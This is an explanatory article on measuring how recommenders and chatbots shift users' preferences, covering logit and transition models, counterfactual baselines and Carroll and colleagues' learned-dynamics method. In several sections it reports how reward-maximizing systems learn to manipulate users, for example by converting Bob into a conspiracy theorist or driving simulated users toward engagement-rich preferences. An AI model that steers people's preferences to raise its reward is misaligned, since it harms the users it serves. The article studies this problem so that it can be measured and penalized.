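# Estimating how people's preferences change in response to AI systems

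## What is being estimated when preferences change?

A recommender system is software that selects a few items from a large stock to show a particular person, such as videos on a home page, posts in a social media feed, or products at the top of a shop's listing. A chatbot makes a similar selection among the answers it could give. Companies build both to serve what people want, but both may also change what people want. For example, someone who signs up for cooking videos and is shown a few about bread may care a great deal about bread a year later. The recommender may have caused this, or she may have developed the interest anyway. Researchers in computer science, economics and psychology try to tell these cases apart using records of what people saw, chose and said.

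Preference change is hard to estimate partly because researchers can't observe preferences directly and have to infer them from clicks and survey answers. To claim that a system changed someone's preferences, they must also compare her current preferences with those she would have had without the system, which they can't observe either.

### One user and two topics

Suppose a platform carries two topics, A and B, and write u for how much more a user wants A than B. At u = 0 she is indifferent; a negative u means that she leans towards B. This number is her preference state, and it can move over time. To get from the state to behaviour one needs a choice model, a rule that turns a preference state and a set of options into the probability of choosing each option. The usual one is the logit model:

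P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βu))

β measures how consistently she acts on u. With β = 1, she picks A about 73% of the time if u = 1 and about 88% if u = 2. As β approaches zero, her choices become random, and as it grows, she almost always picks the topic she prefers. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* shows that choices alone determine only the product of u and β, so u = 2 with β = 1 gives the same choice probabilities as u = 1 with β = 2. Economists have long used such models for one-off and repeated choices. Train's *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* gives the examples of a customer choosing among products and a student choosing an answer on a multiple-choice test.

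The other ingredient is a transition model, P(u_next | u, system action), which gives the probability of each possible next state from the present state and whatever the system has just shown or said. A very simple version, with invented numbers and no randomness, is

u_next = 0.8u + 0.4s

where s is the share of A in this week's feed minus the share of B. Her lean fades by a fifth each week and the feed pushes it one way or the other. Real people may follow no rule of this kind.

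*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses the same architecture with more components. The user has a hidden preference that assigns a value to every possible item. At each step a policy, the system's rule for choosing what to show, uses the history so far to produce a set of items called a slate. The user picks one item by a logit rule, and her internal state then changes in a way that depends on the slate. That state includes her preference and, in the simulations, her belief about what the recommender will show her later.

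### Three tasks

One can estimate what the user wants now by finding the values of u that would make her past choices likely, given the slates she was shown.

Forecasting what she will want in ten weeks if the platform switches to a new policy also requires a transition model. The forecast has to simulate both the policy and the user. The new policy picks a slate, the simulated user chooses from it, her state changes, and the policy reacts to her choice. A model that predicts next clicks very well under the old policy may forecast poorly here, because the new policy can lead to histories that no user in the data had.

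Or one can ask what she would want today if the new policy had been in place since her first day on the platform. Estimating this counterfactual requires the researcher to infer her initial state from her later behaviour, then run the transition model forward from that state under the new policy.

Carroll and colleagues separate the forecast from the counterfactual because existing users have already used some recommender. If a user's tastes stop changing once they reach u = 3, and the old policy has already taken her there, the forecast is 3 under both the old policy and any replacement. An analyst who looked only at forecasts would conclude that the policies have the same effect on her. But if the replacement had run from the start, she might be at 0.8. A company deciding which policy to switch on next week needs the forecast, while a regulator who wants to know what the old system has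 done needs the counterfactual, which is harder to estimate.

### Influence relative to what?

A preference shift is what a person wants at the end of a period minus what they wanted at the start. An induced shift is what they want at the end under one system minus what they would want at the end under a stated alternative, called the baseline. The two shifts can have opposite signs.

Under the fading rule above, a user starts at u = 1 and spends ten weeks with a new system that fills 70% of her feed with A. She ends at 0.82. How far did the system move her?

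| Baseline | Share of A in the feed | u after ten weeks | Induced shift of the new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | no feed (s = 0) | 0.11 | +0.71 |
| Random content from a stock that is 60% A | 60% | 0.46 | +0.36 |
| The old policy | 85% | 1.36 | −0.54 |

Her lean towards A fell from 1 to 0.82 under the new system. With β = 1, she now picks A 69% of the time. She would have picked it 53% of the time with no system, because her lean would have faded almost to nothing, and 80% of the time under the old policy. The new system therefore strengthened her lean compared with no system and weakened it compared with the old policy. "The new system pushes users towards A" and "the new system pulls users away from A" are both correct statements about her, but neither is very informative unless it says what the new system is being compared with.

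*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines influence relative to an inaction policy, one that always does nothing. A system influences a person if the probabilities of the paths her preferences might take differ from what they would be under inaction. The paper concedes that inaction is hard to define in practice; a feed, for example, has to show something. The 2022 paper instead used a recommender that shows random content to represent having no recommender. It also tried the user's initial preferences as a baseline, which treats every change as suspect, including those that would have happened anyway.

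Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that the right baseline is minimal intervention in some settings, but perhaps a human tutor for an educational system. Their measure is the distance between the average preference state under the policy and the average under the baseline, whereas the 2024 definition compares whole distributions. If a feed pushes half its users two points towards A and the other half two points towards B, while the baseline moves nobody, the two averages are the same and the measured divergence is zero. The 2024 definition would register influence. Comparing distributions is therefore better for studying polarization, although it requires much more data.

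Researchers who audit live platforms choose baselines that they can run. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) measures how much more often a kind of content appears in X's algorithmic feed than in its reverse-chronological one. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) reports two baseline rates, one of which is how often a bot met videos matching its assigned interest before marked amplification began. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), four bots first watch the same history. One then keeps following a real user's choices while the others obey fixed rules, such as always taking the top suggestion or a random video from the sidebar. Comparing them separates the recommender's contribution from the user's choices. *Counterfactual assessment of social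 media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed in which attention goes to the accounts a user follows in proportion to how much each one posts. These comparisons are useful, but they concern exposure and viewing. Bots have no preferences that could change, and the list of accounts a person follows may itself partly reflect earlier recommendations.

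### Terms from causal inference

Nobody observes the baseline in this comparison, and the vocabulary for reasoning about it comes largely from medicine. Hernán and Robins (2020) explain that vocabulary in their textbook *Causal Inference*. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) helped apply it to recommender systems, where showing someone an item is analogous to giving a patient a drug.

*Confounding* occurs when something affects both what a system shows people and how they later behave. Suppose our user gets a puppy. She searches for leads, the recommender responds with a slate of dog videos, and for months she watches more dog videos than before. The puppy led to both the slate and the extra viewing, but if the logs don't record the puppy, the slate appears to have caused the extra viewing. Analysts can adjust for common causes they have measured. NHS England's *Common Assumptions in Causal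 Inference Methodology* gives the example of sex in a study of smoking and heart disease. The adjustment succeeds only if there are no other common causes, a condition called conditional exchangeability.

*Randomization* removes the problem. If a coin flip decides who gets which system, both groups will have about equal numbers of puppy owners, and of people with any other trait, measured or not. But most research questions don't allow randomization because it would be unethical, impractical or impossible, according to a UC Davis handout on observational studies.

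*Propensity* is the probability with which the deployed system showed a given item to a given user. If it showed her A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, an analyst can correct for the imbalance by counting each record of A 1.25 times and each record of B five times. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) defines propensity slightly differently, as the probability that a user's rating of an item appears in the data, which depends on whether she chose to rate the item as well as on whether the system showed it.

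*Overlap* is the condition that the old policy sometimes took each action the new policy would take, in similar circumstances. *Causal Inference Book Part I* (2019), a set of notes on the textbook, gives the example of doctors who always transplant a heart when a patient is critical. Their records contain no critical patients without a transplant, so there is no comparison group. A platform that never showed B to people like our user has the same problem, and weighting the data cannot fix it. An analyst can at least check the data for overlap, which isn't possible for conditional exchangeability.

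A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, would determine its value. For example, if every new puppy owner got dog videos and nobody else did, collecting more of the same data would not help separate the effect of the puppy from the effect of the videos.

### Why anyone needs the estimate

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. It has states, actions, a transition function that gives the probability of the next state, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function normally stays fixed. In their 2024 paper Carroll and colleagues let it move. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a set of possible reward functions, one for each cognitive state θ the person might be in, and its transition function is

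T(s_next, θ_next | s, θ, a)

where s is the state of the outside world and a is the system's action. With θ in the place of u, this is the transition model of the A/B user plus her surroundings.

Once θ can change, someone has to choose which θ to use when scoring each step. An obvious choice is the current one, so that the system earns reward for satisfying the preferences the person has at each moment. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders come close to this when they are trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of reward) to maximize clicks over time, because a click reflects the user's state when she clicks.

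They then show what can go wrong, using the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. The first time the system shows him one, he scores that step at −100, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. Three steps therefore total +100, and over any horizon longer than two steps, the policy with the highest total is to convert Bob and keep him converted. They also prove a more general result for a single, irreversible change of preference. If the long-run average reward available after the change is higher than the best average available without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy causes the change. This can happen without any designer intending it, because training can exploit the way Bob changes like any other regularity in the environment.

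Shortening the horizon only partly helps, because a system that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait, which brings an immediate reward but erodes the user's trust later. Other remedies compare the system with inaction. One forbids any policy that makes the person's preferences evolve differently than they would have without the system. Kanwal and Tran propose a looser rule that caps both the divergence from this baseline at each step and the total divergence. Applying either rule requires knowing, at least roughly, how u changes with the system and without it.

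Carroll and colleagues assume that knowledge in the 2024 paper, but they acknowledge that in practice someone would have to learn the transition function. Their sketch of how to learn it assumes that people in the same cognitive state change in the same ways, that the records reveal which state each person was in, and that those records cover the possible transitions. The third assumption is overlap again. The second is the hardest to accept, since Kanwal and Tran treat both preference and belief states as things a system can only infer from behaviour, feedback and language.

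Even a perfect estimate would not settle whether the influence was bad. The 2024 paper has a second example, in which an AI trainer nudges a tired woman called Diana to exercise. She resents the first nudge but is glad of the later ones once she feels energized. The example is mathematically identical to Bob's, but most readers will feel quite differently about it.

### What "preference" stands for in the data

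Suppose our user clicks on A more than she did in the spring. She may have come to like A more, which is a change of taste. She may think the videos about A have improved, which is a belief. She may be tired in the evenings and find A easier to watch, or she may have adopted a political view that A's presenters hold. The choice model represents all of these as a higher u.

Carroll and colleagues chose the term "cognitive state" in 2024 because existing methods for learning what people value also pick up beliefs, emotions, biases and passing appetites, and cannot separate them from preferences. A person who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants breakfast, but it would be odd to say that an assistant changed her values by serving it. Kanwal and Tran keep beliefs in a separate variable and divide preferences into short-term wants, goals, identity and lasting values, which may change at different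 speeds or in opposite directions. This division is sensible in theory, but it means that more hidden quantities have to be estimated from the same clicks.

Empirical researchers choose what to estimate based on what they can measure. Kanwal and Tran cite two Facebook experiments as evidence that platforms shape people, though neither gives a value for u. One altered what 689,003 users saw and tracked the emotion they expressed. The other took people off the site before the 2018 US election and measured their news consumption, political polarization and well-being.

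## What rules do models assume for how preferences change?

The rule that made the A/B user's lean fade by a fifth each week was invented, and many transition models in the research literature were invented in a similar way. A researcher picks an effect that seems plausible, writes an equation for it, chooses the numbers and simulates a recommender serving users whose preferences follow the equation. The choice of equation matters a great deal because some of these rules lead to opposite predictions about the same user.

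Most of the models describe a person by a vector p, a list of numbers with one entry for each feature of the content, such as how funny or violent it is. Each item has a vector v of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives p·v, which represents how much the person likes the item. A negative value means they dislike it.

### Exposure, conditioning and adaptation

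Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, turned three well-known psychological effects into update rules. Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. Their rule for it is

p_next = p + γ(v − p)

so each item moves the person a fraction γ of the way towards it, whether or not she likes it. Take a single feature on which topic A sits at 1 and topic B at −1, and a user at −0.5, who leans towards B. With γ = 0.1, a value from the paper's simulations, showing her A four times takes her to −0.35, −0.22, −0.09 and 0.02, so her lean has just reversed. The fading rule for the A/B user has the same form, since 0.8u + 0.4s equals u + 0.2(2s − u).

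The effect is well established. Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis covered about 200 studies, although much of the research uses stimuli that mean nothing to the subjects, such as Japanese characters for people who don't read Japanese. One experiment closer to what a recommender does showed people pictures of invented products with various proportions. Each extra exposure raised their rating of a proportion by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. Results like these support the direction of the rule but don't give a value of γ for a video feed.

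Operant conditioning is the tendency to repeat behaviour that has brought rewards. Curmei and colleagues treat content as rewarding when it is better than the user expected, and they measure surprise as the arctangent of the gap between her latest rating and a weighted average of her earlier ones. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts in the opposite order, which contradicts its text.) The rule is

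p_next = p + γ|surprise|(±v − p)

with a plus sign for a pleasant surprise and a minus sign for a disappointment. Suppose a user at 0.5 watches A and rates it 0.5. If she was expecting 0.2, she moves up to 0.515. If she was expecting 0.8, she drops to 0.456, which is three times as far, because −v is three times as far from her as v.

With a recommender that always shows the predicted favourite, this rule produces cycles. The user likes the content more and more until her expectations match it, then one slightly poor rating makes her start to get bored, and eventually some other content surprises her. Curmei and colleagues found no record of such cycles in the psychology research they reviewed. Most of the evidence for conditioning comes from animals and concerns behaviour, which may change without a change in preferences, as when a rat learns to press a button for food without necessarily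 coming to like the button.

Hedonic adaptation is the return of happiness to a usual level after a change. The corresponding rule is

p_next = p + γ(p_base − p)

With γ = 0.1, a user at 1 whose baseline is −0.5 moves to 0.85, 0.72 and 0.59 over three steps. The equation doesn't include what the system shows her, so using this rule alone assumes that recommenders have no influence and every system's induced shift is zero. The supporting studies mostly track people's enjoyment over short periods. In one, happiness with a song fell 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute of listening, but this could be boredom as easily as a return to a lasting taste.

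Curmei and colleagues didn't fit any of these rules to data from people, and they explicitly don't claim that the rules will fit data from real recommenders.

### Biased assimilation

Under mere exposure, a person who dislikes something comes round to it. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume that she will turn further against it. In their model of biased assimilation, preferences move towards content that the person likes and away from content that she dislikes:

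p_next ∝ p + η(p·v)v

The symbol ∝ means the model rescales the result to length 1, so only the direction of her preferences matters. Suppose her liking for an item, p·v, starts at 0.2 and η = 0.5. Her liking rises to 0.29, 0.42, 0.57, 0.72 and 0.84 over the first five showings, and is above 0.99 after ten. Someone who starts at −0.2 goes through the same numbers with a minus sign, so two people with nearly the same mild opinion end up at opposite extremes after seeing identical content.

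Earlier work on this rule found that audiences split into two camps when everyone receives the same content. Dean and Morgenstern show that when content is personalized, each person's preferences instead converge on whatever the system keeps showing her. The recommender can therefore simply pick any item she likes slightly and repeat it. The total enjoyment she misses compared with a perfect match stays below a fixed limit, however long she uses the system. People with different tastes also become alike if they receive the same item, an effect the paper calls mode collapse.

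Dean and Morgenstern therefore consider a recommender that tries to keep preferences where they started. If a user's taste lies midway between two similar items, repeatedly recommending either one would pull her taste toward it, but recommending a random mixture of the two can keep her taste roughly in place. Their results are theorems and illustrations, with no user data. They motivate their rule for how preferences change with phenomena such as polarization and online rabbit holes, which several other rules could also produce.

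### Preference amplification

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, include the recommender's own learning in the model. The system gives each item a score s and predicts that the user will like it with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). Her actual probability of liking it is

σ(s) + γ·α·r(s), where r(s) = 2.33·s·exp(−s²)

Here γ is her sensitivity, and α is a scaling factor that keeps the probability between 0 and 1 (it equals 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones). The drift r is strongest at moderate scores and weakens at extreme ones. This reflects the assumption that people with firm opinions rarely change them.

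For example, if an item has one feature, set at 1, and the starting score is 0.5, with γ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 1, the system predicts that a user will like the item 62% of the time, but she likes it 79% of the time. On average, the system then raises the score to 0.67. It now predicts 66%, but her actual rate has risen to 83%, so the score rises again, to 0.84 and then 0.99. A higher score also makes the system show the item more often. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the stock of items, the system's estimate of her preferences grows in length at every step and never settles.

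However, this result follows almost directly from how they define the user. Her liking is the system's prediction plus a push in the same direction, so if the system gave an item a high score by mistake, she would like it because of that score. Curmei and colleagues similarly object that the system's estimates act directly on true preferences in this model, and that real influence may not work that way. The simulations took item features and starting tastes from film and music ratings, but the authors chose the values of γ themselves.

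The paper also reports a large experiment on Facebook's video recommender, involving videos that contained borderline nudity but broke no rules. The researchers found users for whom such videos made up more than 25% of what they saw over a week, and assigned about 37,000 to a treatment group and 37,000 to a control group. For three weeks, the system cut these videos' scores to a tenth of their usual value in the treatment group. Those users saw progressively less of the content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

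This is good evidence that the demotion did not reduce engagement over three weeks, but weak evidence for the drift rule, because nobody measured what the users wanted before and after. Users could instead have engaged more because they had grown tired of the videos or had never much liked them.

### The same exposures under two rules

Boredom has transition models of its own. In *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020), Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues give each item a satiation level z, which builds up when the system shows the item and drains away when it doesn't. Leaving out random noise, their rule is

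z_next = κ(z + 1) if the system shows the item, κz if it does not

enjoyment = b − λz

where b is her enjoyment of the item when it is fresh. Suppose a system shows a user topic A four times and then an unrelated topic C three times. The table follows her liking for A under this rule, with invented values b = 0.5, κ = 0.5 and λ = 0.3, and under mere exposure with γ = 0.1.

| Shown so far | Liking for A under mere exposure | Liking for A under satiation |
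|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A once | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| A four times | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| A four times, C once | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| A four times, C three times | 0.49 | 0.46 |

Repetition increases the user's liking for A under mere exposure and reduces it under satiation, and the break has the opposite effect under each rule. A company that believed in mere exposure could therefore keep showing A. By contrast, Liu and colleagues prove that under satiation, the best plan is to rotate through the items, if all are equally enjoyable when fresh and satiate and recover in the same way. But both rules predict little overall change by the end, so a researcher who surveyed the user only before and after couldn't tell which rule she follows.

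The rules also differ in what counts as a preference. Satiation doesn't change b, so a user who is sick of A still has the same underlying taste for it, just as eating breakfast doesn't change how much a person likes breakfast.

Music listeners' interest in a track may rise with repeated exposure and then fall. In *Discovery Dynamics*, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022) studied 125,000 users of a streaming service, each of whom had encountered at least one track from a newly released album 40 times within two months. They counted a play of at least 30 seconds as a sign of interest. Their fitted curve rose until the twelfth exposure and then fell. For classic rock albums, which most listeners already knew, interest declined steadily. Montoya and colleagues also found a rise and fall in their meta-analysis of 81 articles, but for sounds they found a curve of the opposite shape.

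Anyone who hears a new track 40 times in two months is probably a fan, so the curve may not apply to other people. *Ex2Vec* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2023) included lighter listeners of the streaming service Deezer. Among those with 5 to 16 exposures to a track, interest fell with repeated exposure, while in the heavier groups it rose before falling. But people stop playing songs they are tired of, so grouping listeners by total exposures partly groups them by how their interest changed.

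Sguerra and colleagues also criticize the linear mere-exposure rule because it makes every new interest displace an old one. In the table, liking for A falls during the break only because C pulls the user's whole vector away from A, but a real person can like both. Sguerra and colleagues propose a model in which each play changes only the distance between the listener and that song, and the effect fades with time. They fit the model's parameters to listening logs.

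### Estimating the effect of past choices

*A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (Sadhukhan, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) also estimates its rule from data but assumes less about the rule's shape. A user chooses repeatedly between two options. If R is the share of her past choices that went to the first option, she chooses it next with probability h(R). The only restriction on h is that it never falls as R rises. Choices can also carry weights, such as her rating of each film.

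They applied this to MovieLens, a public collection of 20 million film ratings, treating each rating as a choice between two genres. They had 76,094 users for the comparison of comedy and romance, and fitted h to each user's 11th through 15th choices.

| Past share of comedy | Estimated chance that the next choice is comedy | Confidence set |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 23.5% | 21.0% to 30.1% |
| 33% | 46.7% | 45.2% to 53.4% |
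| 49% | 58.3% | 57.3% to 61.1% |
| 67% | 69.1% | 68.6% to 71.8% |
| 83% | 77.3% | 77.0% to 77.8% |

The sets are about nine percentage points wide at the lowest share and less than one point wide at the highest. Weighting the choices by rating did not improve the predictions much. The estimates also imply that people with extreme histories tend to become more moderate. Someone whose history is 16% comedy picks it more often than that, and someone whose history is 83% comedy picks it less often. If every user followed this function, their shares would drift towards roughly 70%.

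These narrow sets describe how well past choices predict the next one, but they don't show that past choices change preferences. Suppose that nobody's taste ever changes, but half of users always pick comedy with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.3. After ten choices, a user with eight comedies will pick comedy next about 80% of the time, and a user with three about 30% of the time, because they are probably different types of user. The estimated h would rise steeply even without state dependence (a real effect of past choices on present preferences). Sadhukhan and colleagues assume that all users are identical, so their method attributes every such difference to history. They also keep h fixed over time and leave changing preferences for later work.

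### What a simulation can establish

A simulation built on a hand-written rule shows what would happen if people followed the rule, which is useful for checking whether an argument's conclusion follows from its assumptions. For example, Dean and Morgenstern show that personalization need not split users into two camps even if biased assimilation is real. But running the simulation for longer, or with more simulated users, adds no evidence that real people follow the rule.

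The assumed rule can determine which recommender looks better. Curmei and colleagues tested one that shows only items in the direction that a user's estimated preferences have just moved. When preferences were fixed, it offered a worse trade-off between engagement and variety than a standard recommender. When users followed the mere-exposure rule, it did better on both measures and would have looked like an improvement to anyone who checked only those, but it did better because it kept changing users' preferences.

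In the same paper, Curmei and colleagues object that an earlier version of Carroll and colleagues' work on induced preference shifts did not discuss whether people using recommenders behave like its simulated users. Those simulated users adopt whichever preferences they expect to be most convenient, an idea from an economic theory of chosen preferences. Most of these models also leave out the influence of other people. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) includes opinion dynamics, the study of how people's views shift as they influence one another. If a user's friends and her feed push her the same way, a model containing only the feed will attribute both effects to the feed.

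Testing a rule requires a prediction that could turn out wrong. Curmei and colleagues derive some from their simulations. Under mere exposure, estimated ratings should stay fairly steady even as the content changes, while under conditioning they should swing up and down. The researchers propose checking such predictions against records or experiments from a working recommender, but they did not do so.

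## How can a model of preference change be learned from logged choices?

Researchers can learn a transition model from logged data instead of writing one by hand. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), which analyses how recommendations and preferences affect each other over time, names the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues as an example of this approach, and most later discussion starts from that paper. Their method uses the slates that users saw and the items they picked to estimate what the users wanted at each step and what they would want under a recommender that nobody has deployed yet. It needs a rule for how preferences turn into choices, though not for how preferences change. Carroll and colleagues tested it only on simulated users.

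### The hidden state

The method treats the user as a hidden Markov model, a standard statistical model in which an unobserved state changes step by step and produces an observation at each step. Here the unobserved state is the user's internal state, and the observation is the slate and her choice from it. In an ordinary hidden Markov model, the rule for how the state changes is the same at every step, but here the change also depends on the slate. Her choice provides evidence about her state but doesn't change it.

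Someone who knew the transition rule could calculate the best possible estimate of a user's preferences from her choices. Suppose the A/B user is equally likely to be at u = 1 or u = −1, and her choices follow the logit rule with β = 1. She picks A from a slate containing both topics. A user at 1 does this 73% of the time and a user at −1 does it 27% of the time, so the chance that she is at 1 is now 73%. Suppose also that this slate moves a fifth of the users at −1 to 1 and doesn't affect anyone else. The chance that she is at 1 at the next step is then 73% plus a fifth of 27%, or about 78%, and the chance that she picks A again is 63%. Alternating between updating on her choice and applying the transition rule gives exact estimates for any number of steps.

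Nobody knows the rule by which real people's preferences change, so Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to estimate a probability distribution over a user's preferences directly from the user's history.

### Training on choices

The network is a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots. It takes in the slates and choices so far and outputs a belief about the user's next preferences, meaning a probability for each preference she might have. The logs contain no preferences to compare this belief with. The choice model gets around the problem by turning the belief into a prediction about something the logs do contain:

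P(next choice) = Σ P(next choice | u, next slate) × P(u | history)

where the sum runs over all possible values of u. For the user above, a belief of 78% on u = 1 and 22% on u = −1 gives a 63% chance of A. The training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to her actual choice. If she picks A, the penalty is 0.46, compared with 0.69 for a network that gave the two topics even odds. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty over thousands of users. The result contains no explicit transition rule, and whatever the network has learned about preference change is implicit in how its beliefs depend on past slates.

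All this requires a known choice model. Carroll and colleagues concede that specifying one will be challenging, but argue that the problem seems too difficult without this assumption or a similar one. The Baum–Welch algorithm can estimate the transition rule and the choice rule of a hidden Markov model together, but they say it assumes linear transitions and a hidden state with a known number of dimensions. They expect real people to change in non-linear ways, and nobody knows how many dimensions a person's internal state has. They add that earlier work on preference shifts assumed the entire transition model, a much stronger assumption. A researcher could avoid the choice model by predicting only behaviour, but would then have no estimate of preferences.

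Even with the correct choice model, different beliefs can predict the same choices. Certainty that the user is at u = 0.54 also gives a 63% chance of A. Under the first belief, about a fifth of users with her history prefer B, while under the second, they all mildly prefer A. A company worried about polarization would want to know which is true, but on this slate the training penalty is the same for both. More varied slates would distinguish some of these beliefs, though not necessarily all. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the correct belief might be unidentifiable for this reason. They report that this caused no trouble in their experiments, where they restricted each belief to a mixture of four bell-shaped curves. But they could tell that the beliefs were good only because they had programmed the users' true preferences.

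### Simulating another policy

The trained network can simulate a user to forecast her preferences under a new policy. A researcher feeds in the user's real history and obtains a belief about what she wants next. The new policy then picks a slate, and the researcher samples a choice from the probabilities implied by the belief and the choice model. The researcher adds the slate and the simulated choice to the user's history and repeats the cycle up to the chosen date. Each run follows one possible version of the user, because a simulated choice of A counts as evidence in later steps that she likes A. The forecast is the average of the beliefs over many runs.

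The network may have to make predictions for histories unlike any in the logs. Carroll and colleagues are hopeful that it can do this if the logs come from many diverse policies, because the logged histories would then overlap with the new ones.

A separate method estimates counterfactuals. It splits the task between two networks because the logged data never include the same person under two policies.

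The first network works backwards, estimating the user's initial preferences from everything she did after the first step. The researcher trains it with her first choice as the target, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the trained network's estimate with that choice. For example, if the network estimates from her later behaviour a 60% chance that she began at u = 1, and she picked A from her first slate, the chance rises to 80%.

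The second network works forwards like the forecasting one, but it also receives the belief about her initial preferences. It learns by reconstructing users' actual histories. The researcher then runs it from the first step with the new policy choosing the slates.

This method recovers only the user's initial preferences, not the rest of her internal state. It would therefore not distinguish two people who started with the same tastes but different expectations about the platform, even if those expectations would have changed their preferences in different ways.

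### The test on simulated users

In the experiment, each preference and each item is a direction on a circle. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between her preference and the item, so it is 1 when they match and −1 when they are opposite. Each slate is a mixture of item types, and she has to pick something from it, although Carroll and colleagues note that the model could include an option to pick nothing. Users' preferences start near 130°.

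β, which measures how consistently users follow their preferences, depends on where they are on the circle. It is 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. Given a feed with equal amounts of everything, a user at 270° would have an average engagement of about 0.86, and a user at 80° only about 0.45, because she would more often pick items that don't suit her. A recommender trained to maximize engagement is therefore rewarded for moving people to 270°, more than a third of the way around the circle from where they start. Carroll and colleagues chose this set-up to create an incentive to manipulate, and they acknowledge that not every real setting will have one.

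The simulated users follow an adapted version of the theory of chosen preferences. They expect future slates to resemble the most common items in the current one, and they tend to adopt preferences that would make those slates more engaging. They are fairly reluctant to change because they give a weight of 0.9 to engagement as judged by their current preferences and 0.1 to engagement as judged by the new ones.

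The researchers generated 10,000 histories of 10 steps each, trained the network on 7,500 and tested it on the rest. They compared it with an "oracle", exact inference using the true transition rule, which is the best any method could do. The network predicted the next preferences about as well as the oracle and estimated initial preferences only slightly less accurately. Its counterfactual estimates were weaker, which Carroll and colleagues attribute to the approximate estimate of initial preferences and to the change of policy.

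They then gave the network a wrong choice model, with different values of β around the circle. Its estimates of preferences remained close to the oracle's, although they got worse as the choice model became less accurate. Less accurate choice models also predicted unseen choices less well, which is useful because a company could check those predictions against real data. But the test changed only how consistent users were at each point on the circle. It didn't include users who click on whatever is at the top of the page, for example, so it doesn't show how well the method would work with a choice model of the wrong form.

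Carroll and colleagues also simulated 1,000 users under a recommender that shows random content, and the predicted spread of preferences looked similar to the true one. They present this as a test on a policy that the training data did not include, but it was a fairly easy test because, in half of the logged histories, the old policy showed the random recommender's slate 80% of the time. If the old policy chose independently at each step, about 540 of the 10,000 histories would contain only that slate.

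According to the paper, the logged policies picked slates at random, regardless of the user's earlier choices. Real recommenders respond to users' past behaviour, which introduces confounding that this experiment could not have revealed.

### Safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues name two preference changes that they consider fairly safe and flag any policy whose effects differ a lot from these, rather than trying to define which changes are bad. The first "safe shift" is no change from initial preferences. The second is the change that occurs under a random recommender, which they call the natural preference shift. Ideally they would use the preferences of someone who had seen and considered all the content on the platform, but nobody can do that. Random slates at least prevent the recommender from steering users' preferences.

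To measure how far a policy departs from a safe shift, they take the items that users pick under the policy and evaluate them twice:

distance = engagement judged by actual preferences − engagement judged by safe preferences

summed over all steps. Suppose a recommender has moved a user from 130° to 270°, where she picks an item at 270°. Her engagement with it is 1. By her initial preferences it would be −0.77, and if the random recommender would have taken her to 80°, it would be −0.98 by those preferences. The distances for this step are therefore 1.77 and 1.98.

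These distances can also serve as a penalty in training. In their experiments, the researchers gave equal weight to the user's current, initial and random-baseline preferences, which amounts to subtracting a third of each distance from engagement. They trained recommenders with and without the penalty. Some were myopic, meaning they maximized the score one step at a time, while others used reinforcement learning to maximize it over a long horizon. The table shows the results when both training and evaluation used the true simulated users. Each figure is the total engagement with the items picked, averaged over 1,000 histories.

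| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-baseline preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty had the highest engagement, but it drove users far from their initial preferences and concentrated them in one region of the circle. Users ended up picking items that, on average, they would have slightly disliked if they had used the random recommender. The myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree.

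The penalty largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting drop in engagement as slight, but it was about 30% (from 7.49 to 5.28), which a company might not accept. The penalized recommender had the best sum partly because it was designed to maximize that sum, so the table can't show that users were better off.

In the bottom row, the distance from the initial preferences is −0.93 because the items users picked under the penalized long-horizon recommender suited their initial preferences better than their current ones. Preferences can still have moved when the distance is negative, since the measure detects a shift only through its effect on how users would value the items they pick.

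In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues criticized both baselines. Serving a person's initial preferences can change him for the worse. In one of their examples, a system that does this encourages a man called Derek to become a poet. It keeps encouraging him even after he turns out to be unhappy as a poet, because it still evaluates outcomes by his initial preferences. The natural-shift baseline avoids tying people to their initial preferences, but it doesn't aim to help them develop in better ways than they would have on their own, and it can still reward undesirable influence. The paper treats it as one of eight possible objectives, all of which have weaknesses.

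### Could the learned model judge the policies?

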